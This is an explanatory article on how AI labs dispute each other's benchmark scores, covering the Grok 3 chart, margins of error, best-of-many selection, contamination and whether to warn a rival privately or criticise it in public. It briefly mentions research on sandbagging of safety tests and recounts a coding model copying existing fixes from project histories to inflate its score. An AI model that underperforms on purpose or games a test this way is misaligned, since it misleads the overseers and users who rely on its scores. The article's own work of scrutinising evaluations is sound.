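# Raising concerns about a rival AI lab's test results: private correction and public criticism

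## Why AI companies dispute each other's test scores

When an AI company releases a new model, it publishes test results to show how good the model is. Many of these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, and the company usually prints them next to the scores of competing models. Nobody has to approve these comparisons before the company publishes them. Employees of a rival company sometimes conclude that a number is wrong, or that it is correct but misleading. They then have to decide whom to tell, and whether to do it privately or in public.

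### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, employees of OpenAI and of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had this argument in public. xAI had presented its new model, Grok 3, in a livestream on 17 February. The tests included AIME 2025, that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, according to Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. There are two papers a year, for a total of 30 questions. xAI's chart put Grok 3 and its smaller sibling, Grok 3 mini, above o3-mini-high, then OpenAI's best publicly available model.

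However, the bars measured different things. The top of each Grok bar showed a score at "cons@64" ("consensus at 64"), where the model answers each question 64 times and its most common answer is graded. The bar for o3-mini-high showed its score with one attempt per question, and xAI left out that model's cons@64 score.

The rule can lift a score a lot. Suppose a model finds the right answer to some question on 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers scatter over many numbers, none of which turns up more than 10% of the time. With one attempt it earns the point four times in ten. With 64 attempts it will give the right number about 26 times and the commonest wrong one about six times, so it earns the point almost always. (The rule can also hurt. If a model keeps falling for the same wrong answer, the vote locks the mistake in.)

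Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores under both rules, in per cent:

| Model | One attempt | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | missing from xAI's chart |

The models' order reverses when each gets one attempt. TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3’s benchmarks?* (2025) made the same point and noted that xAI was advertising Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI."

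On 20 February Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, wrote on X that it was disappointing to see the incentives for the Grok team to "cheat and deceive", and that o3-mini was better "in every eval". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied the same day: "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reprinted both posts.

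Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published a chart that mixed the two rules, but he overstated his point. The chart compared OpenAI's own models and, as Data Phoenix observed, put the new one at a disadvantage. That model, o3-mini-high, beat the older o1 with one attempt to o1's 64, whereas Grok 3 needed the extra attempts to win.

Power overstated his case too. xAI had shown its one-attempt scores, with the gain from the extra attempts as a shaded band on the bars, but viewers had to guess what the band meant. The researcher Nathan Lambert asked about it the day after the livestream, in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*. xAI's written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), then named cons@64 as the scoring rule behind the 93.3%. Power's phrase "every eval" was also risky. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3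 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on an older AIME, a set of science questions and a coding test. Power named Grok 3 and not the mini, so his sentence may be literally true, but many readers will have taken it to cover both.

AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so scores on it have wide margins of error. *MathArena* (2025), a research project that runs models on new competition problems, put o3-mini-high at 86.7%, plus or minus 6.1 points, and Grok 3 mini at 81.7%, plus or minus 6.9. The 5-point gap is smaller than either margin, so nobody can be confident from this exam alone which model is better on a single attempt.

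A third person, who posts on X as Teortaxes, redrew the chart with nearly every model at cons@64, then joked that some people saw the plot as an attack on OpenAI and others as an attack on Grok. TechCrunch wrote that the truth was "somewhere in between" the two companies' positions. It also reported Lambert's objection, which applies to every chart, that nobody outside the companies knew how much computation each model had used to reach its best score, or how much that had cost.

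### Who produces the scores

Developers test their own models before release and publish the results, known as self-reported scores. Independent evaluators also test models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) names Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, which compare many models, and METR, which focuses on claims about what models can do autonomously. Sometimes a developer approaches an evaluator. Scientific American reported that xAI contacted the ARC Prize Foundation with results for Grok 4, and the foundation then ran its own test.

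To show that its model beats its rivals' models, a company needs scores for those models too. Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5 gave that model 80.3% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Such tables can change after publication. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI altered scores for its own GPT-6 Astra and for Anthropic's models after launch.

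A company can get a rival's test score by copying it or by running the rival's model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Twenty-two of the reports copied some or all of their comparison scores from elsewhere. Eight reran the competing models under one setup, and eight included third-party testing.

Copying a score is risky because one model can have several. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, found three different AIME 2025 results for the same checkpoint (one saved version of a model) of Qwen3.5-122B: 92.92 from Red Hat AI, 90.36 from NVIDIA and 89.48 from Li Auto. On another benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 in an NVIDIA report and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. Such differences often come from the harness, the software around a model during a test, including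 the prompts, tools, memory handling and limits on time or length. A company that copies scores can choose whichever figure suits it and still cite a respectable source.

Rerunning the rival's model removes that problem but creates another, because the company has little reason to get the best performance out of it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a count by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than conventional numerical methods. Sixty of them under-reported how well the conventional methods did. Product launches differ from research papers about equations, but an AI company testing a competitor's model has at least as much reason to stop tuning it early.

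In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled public results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. They could compare the same measurement across organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, as with the 30 AIME questions, because the threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. But readers often lack the information to work out what else might explain a gap. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairings with scores from both the developer and an outsider. The developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders gave about a sixth of them.

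### What depends on a score

Buyers use scores to choose a model, and operators and regulators use them to judge whether a system is ready for use. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) point out that journalists also report scores to a wider public, and that the lab at the top of a ranking gains downloads, citations and trust. Companies therefore spend money to raise their scores. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to score highly on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

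The Grok 3 launch shows how much can depend on leading for a few days. Around that time, xAI was in talks to raise up to $10 billion at a valuation of $75 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Wccftech's *xAI claims Grok 3 is the world’s smartest AI* (2025). xAI's launch post ended with an invitation to apply for jobs there. In his review *Go Grok Yourself*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Musk badly wanted to claim the smartest model in the world in the short time before OpenAI released its next ones. He also took for granted that a company which shows only a handful of benchmarks has selected them.

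A company can go further and publish its own benchmark. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety test for AI in mental health, warns that a developer may release a new model together with a new benchmark on which that model ranks first, probably because the developer could optimise for the test during training.

### Five kinds of misreporting

Misreporting, as the word is used from here on, means publishing a result that is false, or one that misleads because it leaves out a condition that matters. It implies nothing about intent. The faults that critics allege fall into five kinds:

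- Arithmetic or chart error: the Indian company Sarvam printed an AIME score as "88.3 (96.7)" in a row for tests with tools, and did not explain which figure was for the model without them, as *Rufus-Air* noticed.
- Undisclosed difference in test conditions: a chart sets a model with 64 attempts beside a model with one, and does not explain the shading.
- Selection of the best of many runs or versions: Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks.
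- Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data: *MathArena* found strong signs of it for AIME 2024, whose answers had long been online.
- False statement: a lab declares that it never trained on a benchmark's questions when its staff know that it did. (This example is invented.)

A critic who mistakes one kind of dispute for another will make the wrong accusation. For example, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark that Epoch had built, and its result did not match the figure OpenAI had promoted. TechCrunch (2025) declined to call OpenAI's figure a false statement. OpenAI's earlier results had included a lower-bound score that agreed with Epoch's, and Epoch said that its setup probably differed from OpenAI's and that it had used an updated set of problems. The mismatch looks much more like a difference in test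 conditions than a false statement.

FrontierMath also drew suspicion of contamination, and outsiders had less evidence to judge by. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, that OpenAI and Epoch kept their partnership secret until o3 appeared, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise, but it means that a critic had no written term to hold the company to.

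### Safety results

The examples so far are mostly capability scores, which measure how well a model does a task. Safety results concern the harm a model might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score is flattering on a safety test because it makes the model look harmless. Careless testing will produce a low score, for instance by giving the model only one attempt, poor tools and a clumsy prompt.

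A customer who buys a model because of an inflated mathematics score will probably notice within a week, but an understated danger can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Governments have also started to rely on these tests. Eriksson and colleagues list several provisions of the EU AI Act that depend on benchmarks, including the one for deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. They also cite research on "sandbagging", in which a developer programs a model to underperform on a test, and evidence that scores on safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company could pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

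On public benchmarks, outside checking is better for safety than for other subjects. Reuel and colleagues put developer-only reporting at 0.8% for safety benchmarks, against 15.1% for tests in which a model carries out tasks as an agent. The picture is less clear for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers varied considerably in what they disclosed. Some may withhold example questions because these could reveal dangerous information, and the paper suggests that they share the full details with an independent third party instead. A rival that finds a fault in such a test has the same difficulty, since publishing the evidence could also reveal dangerous information.

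### Why the critic is so often a competitor

A rival lab's staff run the same benchmarks on their own models, have the computing power to repeat a test, and know from experience which settings raise a score. OpenAI employees pointed out the missing cons@64 score for o3-mini-high, and they were the people most likely to notice because it was their model.

Employees of a rival lab gain if the other company looks bad. They choose whose charts to examine, and they may be slower to find fault with their own employer's, which is why Babuschkin's reply stung. This is a reason to check their claims, some of which are easy to verify. Anyone could look at xAI's chart and see that a score was missing, but a competitor's opinion on whether xAI meant to deceive is very weak evidence.

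Someone in Power's position can raise a concern in four ways. Private notice means telling the lab before telling anyone else. Staged disclosure means also giving the lab a date after which the critic will publish. Referral means taking the concern to a leaderboard operator, an independent evaluator, a regulator or a court. Public criticism means stating the concern openly, under one's own name or one's employer's.

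Three days after the livestream, Power used the last of these, and xAI issued a public denial the same day. TechCrunch, Data Phoenix and LatestLY mention no private message beforehand.

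## Checking whether a reported score is wrong

An employee who doubts a rival's score should first check whether anything is wrong with it. Reading the small print takes a few minutes and sometimes explains the number. Rerunning a coding benchmark properly can use more than a billion tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), so it makes sense to try the quicker checks first.

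### Reading the footnotes

In one week around the start of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model with a score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Nobody had run the four models in one experiment, so these scores don't reliably rank them. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced where the companies got the scores in their comparison tables. According to Google's notes, other companies' scores are self-reported unless marked otherwise, and its DeepSWE comparisons came from a public leaderboard. Meta used the same leaderboard. Marie inferred OpenAI's source from one row of its table, which repeats four of Anthropic's scores exactly (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3).

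A critic has to find out who measured a score before complaining about it. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Anthropic and Google both report 75.4% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reports 68.3%. Google took its figure from Anthropic's announcement, so the two matching scores are not independent measurements.

Marie objects when a company runs a fresh test of its new model with the newest harness and the most thinking time, then prints older or lower-effort results for its competitors. He doesn't object to copying as such. However, a large discrepancy doesn't prove that this happened. On the AutomationBench test, Anthropic reports 26.9% for its own Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reports 50.3% and 46.7% for the same models. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead, but Meta's figures are about twice as high as Anthropic's, so Meta clearly wasn't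 marking its competitors down here. The two companies more likely used different versions of the test, or different tools, limits or scoring.

### Matching the model and the settings

A rerun tests the published score only if it uses the same model under the same conditions. The critic needs to know the exact checkpoint, the number of attempts, the harness and the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before answering).

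Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives an idea of how much each of these matters. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is about as simple as a benchmark gets. Even so, the common software packages for running it word the instructions differently and use different temperatures, which control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. OpenAI alone has published two packages, with default temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. Epoch tried various prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that difference wasn't statistically significant, and Epoch saw variation of the same size without changing the setup.

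The harness matters much more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from public Python projects and runs tests on its fixes. On this benchmark, Epoch found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the difference was up to 15 points. The four DeepSWE scores above span only 8. (ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, is another where the harness makes a large difference.)

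A critic who tests an open model through a hosting company also risks the host serving it badly. Epoch found hosts that refused requests when busy, returned empty answers, or stopped the model before it had finished. One of them, Amazon Bedrock, never received the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss that Epoch had sent through an intermediary, so the model scored the same at all three effort levels. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch chart in which GLM-4.6, another open model, scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best hosts and below 40% with two others.

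In this experiment, Epoch counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it doesn't do for the scores it publishes. The chart therefore shows what can happen when a tester never reads the error log. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem for critics because they are most eager to test a rival's model in the week it comes out. The developer's own service is the safest reference, but the interface used to reach it can also affect the score. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

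Another check is whether the score covers every task in the benchmark. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it could run only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems. A model that solves 70% of those 477 tasks would score below 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

### How large a gap has to be

Even with identical settings, two scores will rarely match exactly. The standard error of a score is

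√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of questions. It measures how far the score would typically move if the examiners had picked a different set of questions of the same kind. For a model that scores 80% on the 30 AIME problems, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7.3 percentage points. For one that scores 75% on 500 coding tasks, it is about 1.9.

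When comparing two models, one has to multiply by √2, because both scores carry this error. Multiplying again by 1.96 gives a gap that two equally good models would exceed only about one time in twenty:

| Test | Score | Standard error | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 30 questions | 80% | 7.3 points | about 20 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, 198 questions | 77% | 3.0 points | about 8 points |
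| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 75% | 1.9 points | about 5 points |

Many launch-day claims of first place rest on smaller gaps than these. A critic's argument that the rival's model is second will often rest on a gap that small too.

Someone with the results for each question can detect smaller differences between models. Suppose model A solves 40 coding tasks that B fails, B solves 20 that A fails, and they agree on the other 440. A leads by 20 tasks, or 4 points, which is less than the 5 in the table. But the 440 tasks on which they agree don't show which model is better, and the standard error calculated from the other 60 is only about 1.5 points. The lead is therefore larger than two standard errors, or about 3 points. Launch tables give only totals, so a critic usually has to ask the lab for the results on each question.

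The table also doesn't apply when a rival reruns the same model on the same questions. Nobody has drawn new questions, so the two scores can differ only because the model behaves differently from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each with every combination of two harnesses and two temperature settings. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the typical spread (the standard deviation) was 1.5 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which should in theory make a model give the same output every time.

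In two such runs on one bug, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

The run-to-run spread is usually smaller than the formula above suggests, because tasks that a model always solves or always fails add nothing to it. Devstral-2, the best of the three models, averaged 63.5% with one harness. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for that score, but the standard deviation across runs was 1.1. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times and found a standard deviation of 0.94 in its overall score, on a scale of 100, even though the model passed 16 of the 32 test points in some runs and failed them in others. A critic therefore learns very little from rerunning a few tasks from a rival's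 demonstration and seeing the model fail.

Suppose a lab has published 75% on SWE-bench Verified, and a rival's rerun gives 72%. With one run each and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, gaps of up to about 4 points can easily arise by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each side needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference. Their runs used an average of 213 million tokens each, so nine would take almost two billion. Two runs each are enough to detect a 5-point difference.

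### The BridgeBench false alarm

In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark called BridgeBench, claimed in a viral X post that Anthropic had secretly made Claude Opus 4.6 worse. "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED", it wrote. "BridgeBench just proved it." The model's accuracy on a test for hallucinations (made-up statements) had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week, and its rank had fallen from second to tenth.

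The computer scientist Paul Calcraft then pointed out that the old score came from six tasks and the new one from thirty. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reprints his reply. On the six tasks that both tests shared, the model had scored 87.6% before and 85.4% now, and most of that difference came from a single made-up statement in a test that BridgeMind had run only once. (The 87.6% doesn't match BridgeMind's 83.3%, so the two probably calculated accuracy differently.)

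BridgeMind could have used the formula to see how uncertain its six-task score was. If each task counted as right or wrong, a score of 83.3% on six tasks has a standard error of about 15 points, as large as the whole drop. More importantly, the 24 new tasks may have been harder, in which case repeating the tests any number of times would not have made the comparison fair.

BridgeMind had some reason to be suspicious. Okoth reports that Anthropic had changed how the model decides how long to think, and had later lowered the default effort to medium. Users had complained for weeks, and an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions found that the model was reasoning much less than before. So the product may well have changed for people who used the default settings. But BridgeMind claimed to have proved this with a test that couldn't show it, and the argument turned to BridgeMind's mistake.

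### The best of many versions

A lab can also get a flattering score by trying many times and publishing the best result. Suppose it builds N versions of a model that are all equally good, tests each once and reports the highest score. On average that score will be

p + m × SE,

where p is the true score, SE is the standard error, and m is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For two versions m is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54, and for 27 it is about 2.0. It grows slowly after that, and even a hundred versions bring it only to 2.5.

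If a lab tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 75% on 500 coding tasks, and publishes the best result, it can expect to report about 79%. On the 30 AIME problems, the best of 27 versions with a true score of 80% would get about 28 right, or 93%. The formula gives nearly 95%, but it is less accurate for short tests when scores are near 100%.

These figures assume that luck affects each version's score independently. In practice all the versions answer the same questions, so an easy set raises every score. Picking the best version helps only to the extent that luck varies between versions. If that variation is no more than the 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of one model, picking the best of 27 gains 3 points on the coding test instead of 4. In one of their setups, Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3%, and picking the best of its ten runs would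 have given 25.2%.

A critic can't see how many versions a lab tried. But if the lab published the best of several results, luck probably raised that score, and a new run of the released model will tend to score lower, even though the lab really did obtain the published score. A lower score on retesting is therefore a reason to ask how the lab chose its result. It isn't enough for an accusation, because a lab that ran the test only once and got lucky could see the same drop. How much selection matters in practice is disputed, notably for Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

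Taking the best result is also legitimate if the reader knows about it. Epoch AI explains that its index of model capabilities uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

### Comparing with independent runs

A critic can save a lot of money if an independent evaluator has already tested the model. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own runs. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 1.2-point difference is about half a standard error, and it would have to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Meta's reported score for Llama 4 Maverick exceeded Epoch's by the most, 2.8 points, which is exactly one standard error. None of the eight differences was significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation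 is rare.

This is reassuring about GPQA-Diamond, but the test could only have detected large exaggerations. Epoch's standard error for Claude Opus 4.1 was 3.2 points, so Anthropic could have overstated that score by 6 points without the difference being statistically significant. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those were higher than Epoch's. On average, the seven scores were about one point higher, which could be due to chance or slightly better tuning. Epoch also notes that it tested one model per company on one benchmark. On the more varied benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined, different organisations' scores agreed much less often.

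For coding agents, the critic has to check what the independent evaluator was trying to measure. The SWE-bench team sometimes runs the current models itself, all with the same simple harness. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed one of these rounds because the labs hadn't reported the results themselves. The shared harness makes the leaderboard good for comparing models. But a lab that used its own, more elaborate harness will usually get a higher score, and the difference doesn't show that the lab's score is wrong.

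### Leaked answers

The last check is for contamination. The simplest method is to compare a model's score on old questions with its score on questions that appeared after its training. Suppose a model gets 90% on last year's AIME and 75% on this year's. With 30 questions in each set, the 15-point drop has a standard error of almost 10 points, so it isn't conclusive. This year's exam may also be harder, so a critic should check whether other models dropped by as much.

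A mistake in the answer key can be more revealing, because a model that gives the same wrong answer may well have seen the key. Such mistakes are common enough to be useful. Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the lower tiers of the first version of FrontierMath and 40% in the hardest tier, though some of these may be errors of other kinds. Outsiders can't run this check on a benchmark whose questions are secret, so the owner has to do it.

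Answers can also leak during the test, when a model with web access finds them online. Finding such a leak doesn't show how much the score should change. Anthropic rechecked the results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on the model's abilities and safety. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, it identified 11 more cases in which its multi-agent setup had reached an answer in an unintended way. It reran those 11 with the leaks blocked, and the model still got eight right, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

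The leak was more serious in the case of IQuest-Coder. IQuestLab, the AI research arm of a Beijing hedge fund, released this coding model on 1 January 2026. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a review on a small technology site, the lab first claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 77.2%. People were surprised that a model with only 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could score higher. One commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News suspected that IQuestLab had trained it on the test questions, but said this was unconfirmed.

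The actual cause was that the model had looked up existing fixes in the projects' histories and copied them. Each SWE-bench task gives the model a copy of a software project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug. The project's folder also holds its history, which in IQuestLab's test ran past the date of the bug report and included the fix. The Decoder credits the discovery to a developer who posts on X as Xeophon. IQuestLab had published the logs of its test runs, so outsiders could read what the model had done.

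SWE-bench's maintainers already knew about the flaw. One of them wrote on Hacker News that they had fixed it and that testers should use the updated files. Another member of the team wrote in a separate Hacker News thread that they had mistakenly believed their code hid the later history. According to AiCybr, IQuestLab had used an outdated version. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch avoids the problem in its own tests by deleting all history after the original bug report and cutting off network access.

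IQuestLab reran the test with the official files and got 76.2%. Its *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family* now reports that figure beside a link to a public clarification. The correction lowered the score by 26 of 500 tasks, which moved the model from 4 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1 point below it. The 5-point gap alone would have been weak evidence against the original score, because it is only slightly larger than the difference two honest runs might produce, and a critic using a different harness could easily have got it for other reasons. The logs were conclusive because anyone could see in them that the model had read the answer.

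### What the evidence allows a critic to claim

These checks lead to different conclusions, and a critic should claim only what the evidence supports. Four claims come up again and again, each harder to prove than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We get a different number" | The critic's own result, with the settings, the number of runs and the margin of error |
| "A condition was left out" | The lab's published material, including the footnotes, and a reason to think that the condition changes the comparison |
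| "The score is wrong" | A rerun under the lab's own settings with a gap too large for chance, or a fault that is visible in the logs |
| "They meant to mislead" | Evidence of what the lab's staff knew when they published |

A rival can make the first claim without knowing why the numbers differ, but it should mention if the gap is within the margin of error. The second claim doesn't require a rerun, and OpenAI's staff didn't need one to criticise the Grok 3 chart. But Boris Power made the fourth claim when he wrote "cheat and deceive", and his evidence supported only the second.

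The third claim is stronger if the critic can explain the error and estimate its size. Xeophon discovered how IQuest-Coder had got its answers, but people didn't learn how much the leak had raised its score until IQuestLab repeated the test.

Outsiders can rarely prove the fourth. Honest errors also tend to be in a lab's favour, so a favourable error doesn't show that the lab knew about it. Developers look for a bug when a new model scores surprisingly badly, but they are more likely to believe a surprisingly good score and publish it. Even a series of favourable mistakes may therefore come from careless checking.

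Better evidence of fraud would be an internal message, testimony from someone who was there, or a lab that keeps advertising a number after seeing proof that it is wrong. IQuestLab's conduct suggests a mistake. A commenter on Hacker News argued that the lab had published the logs that exposed the error, which somebody trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. Another replied that the lab's researchers can't have looked at a single one of those logs. The evidence supports that charge of carelessness much better than a charge of fraud.

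## Private notice or public criticism: the arguments

A critic who has done these checks and believes that a rival's score is wrong or misleading has to decide whether to tell the rival before going public. Bloggers have debated similar questions at length, particularly in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often review charities' work in public. Most of their arguments also apply to AI labs, although some lead to different conclusions when the critic works for a competitor.

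### Reasons to tell the lab first

The blogger jefftk (2023) argues in *Run Posts By Orgs* that critics should usually send an organisation a draft about a week before publishing. Outsiders often lack important details, and with notice the organisation can publish its reply at the same time as the criticism. Without notice, its staff must either drop their other work and write a reply over the weekend, or respond after most readers have moved on.

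The point about missing details applies strongly to test scores, because an outsider may use a billion tokens investigating a discrepancy that an engineer at the lab could explain in one sentence. A message to Anthropic might also have prevented BridgeMind's false alarm about Claude Opus 4.6, since Anthropic had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the comparison.

Giving a lab private notice can improve the draft criticism even if the lab never answers. Data Colada, a blog on which three behavioural scientists check published research, sends its drafts to the researchers concerned seven days before posting. One of the three writes that this practice has done more than anything else to make him civil. Part of the benefit comes before any reply, because he anticipates which remarks will irritate the recipients and removes them.

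The argument about late replies is more contested. jefftk's example is a post that asked on what basis Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, had given $1.6 million to a consultancy. He thought the post read like an exposé of corruption, and that Founders Pledge was right to answer quickly, before many people formed a view that even the post's author later agreed was wrong. Another commenter under *Run Posts By Orgs* found nothing alarming in the same post. He also doubted that anyone would make a large donation or choose an employer without going back to check whether the organisation had replied. jefftk answered that opinions mostly build up from many small impressions, and that nobody rechecks hundreds of old posts before giving a friend informal advice.

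jefftk is probably right about this, and it is truer of a screenshot on X than of a long post on a forum. But the same thing happens to the people who saw the lab's original chart. If they never see a correction, they go on believing the inflated score, and every day of private discussion adds to their number. So the fact that corrections reach few people is a reason to get an accusation right, and also a reason to correct a wrong score quickly.

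A critic can give notice without asking for permission to publish. *Poll advance notice of critical posts*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, defines meaningful notice as enough time for the organisation to have a reasonable chance to reply when the criticism appears. The critic need not give the organisation all the time it wants, enter into a discussion or change the text. Most suggested notice periods are between one and two weeks. Without a fixed publication date, an organisation can keep asking for more time until the critic gives up, which amounts to a veto that readers never find out about. jefftk thinks it polite to wait a few extra days if a key person is away, but he is happy for critics to refuse further delays.

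### Reasons to publish without warning

In *Arguing without warning*, the blogger dynomight thinks critics have no obligation to give notice. He argues that careful criticism is already scarce because people get little credit for checking someone else's work. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan published the spreadsheets behind a well-known book on education, and nobody took any interest in them. Dynomight expects fewer people to bother if they also have to write to their targets and wait.

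jefftk accepts that his proposal would lose some good posts, since he himself sometimes writes only because he can publish straight away. For a lab's employee the obstacle is probably bigger. An engineer can post about a rival's chart in ten minutes, but a formal message to the rival may have to go through the employer's lawyers.

Making notice easier to give works better than waiving it for critics who would otherwise give up. A critic who uses such a waiver has to admit to it and will look lazy, and the critics who do give up can't complain about the rule because nobody knows that they had anything to say. Notice is easier to give if a critic can send a short question at the start ("did you use one attempt or several?") instead of a polished draft at the end, and the answer may show that there is nothing to write about. This only works if labs answer such questions, and a lab that ignores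 them has a weak claim to see drafts.

Private messages often do go unanswered. dynomight read a paper on education that left out some of the coefficients from its main statistical analysis. He wrote to the researchers several times and tried to reach them on Twitter, then published a critique, and heard nothing. The writer Freddie deBoer emailed them too and got no reply. This is a single anecdote, and correction rates in science are better evidence of how people respond. The risk of silence is a good argument against waiting for an answer, but a weaker one against sending the email, because a critic who names a date and publishes on it regardless loses a week at most.

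dynomight also thinks that settling a disagreement in private deprives other people of the argument. Suppose a rival asks a lab why its score is so high, learns that the model had 64 attempts at each question, and drops the matter. Some readers never noticed the small print and would have objected to it, but they will go on admiring the score. Others were suspicious and would have accepted the explanation, but they will go on distrusting a score that was perfectly honest. A critic can avoid both problems by publishing the answer. jefftk counts "this checked out" as a good outcome of an investigation, and a short post with that message would help both groups.

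A related argument is that a lack of complaints is informative only if people would make their complaints public. One commenter under *Run Posts By Orgs*, who works for Lightcone, said that nobody needs to check with the organisation before criticising its work. He wants people to be able to trust Lightcone, and they can do so only if they would have heard any bad news. Similarly, if labs settled all their disputes over scores by email, people couldn't tell whether a lab with no public complaints against it was honest or whether its competitors had complained only in private.

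One argument for private notice is that it can clear up a misunderstanding, but dynomight replies that what an author meant doesn't much matter, because most people will see only what the author wrote. The strength of this reply depends on what the critic is claiming. xAI's chart didn't explain what a shaded band meant, and a private explanation to a critic wouldn't have helped other viewers. But if the critic doubts that a lab really scored 81%, the lab may know something about its test run that settles the question.

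dynomight even suggests skipping notice on purpose when it would be easy, so that nobody comes to expect it. The philosopher Nobis, in *Don't be a Drive-By Critic*, complains about exactly these critics, who could easily contact their target to check that they have understood it and don't. For test scores Nobis has the better of this. A critic who could learn the cause of a discrepancy from one email, and declines to send it in order to make a point about etiquette, is choosing to know less.

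Critics may also fear retaliation. Commenters on *Run Posts By Orgs* pointed out that people who have worked for a badly run organisation are often too afraid even to admit their fear, and jefftk added an exception for such cases. A rival lab's employees are safer than most critics because their own employer will usually be pleased with them, though they may hope to work for the other lab one day.

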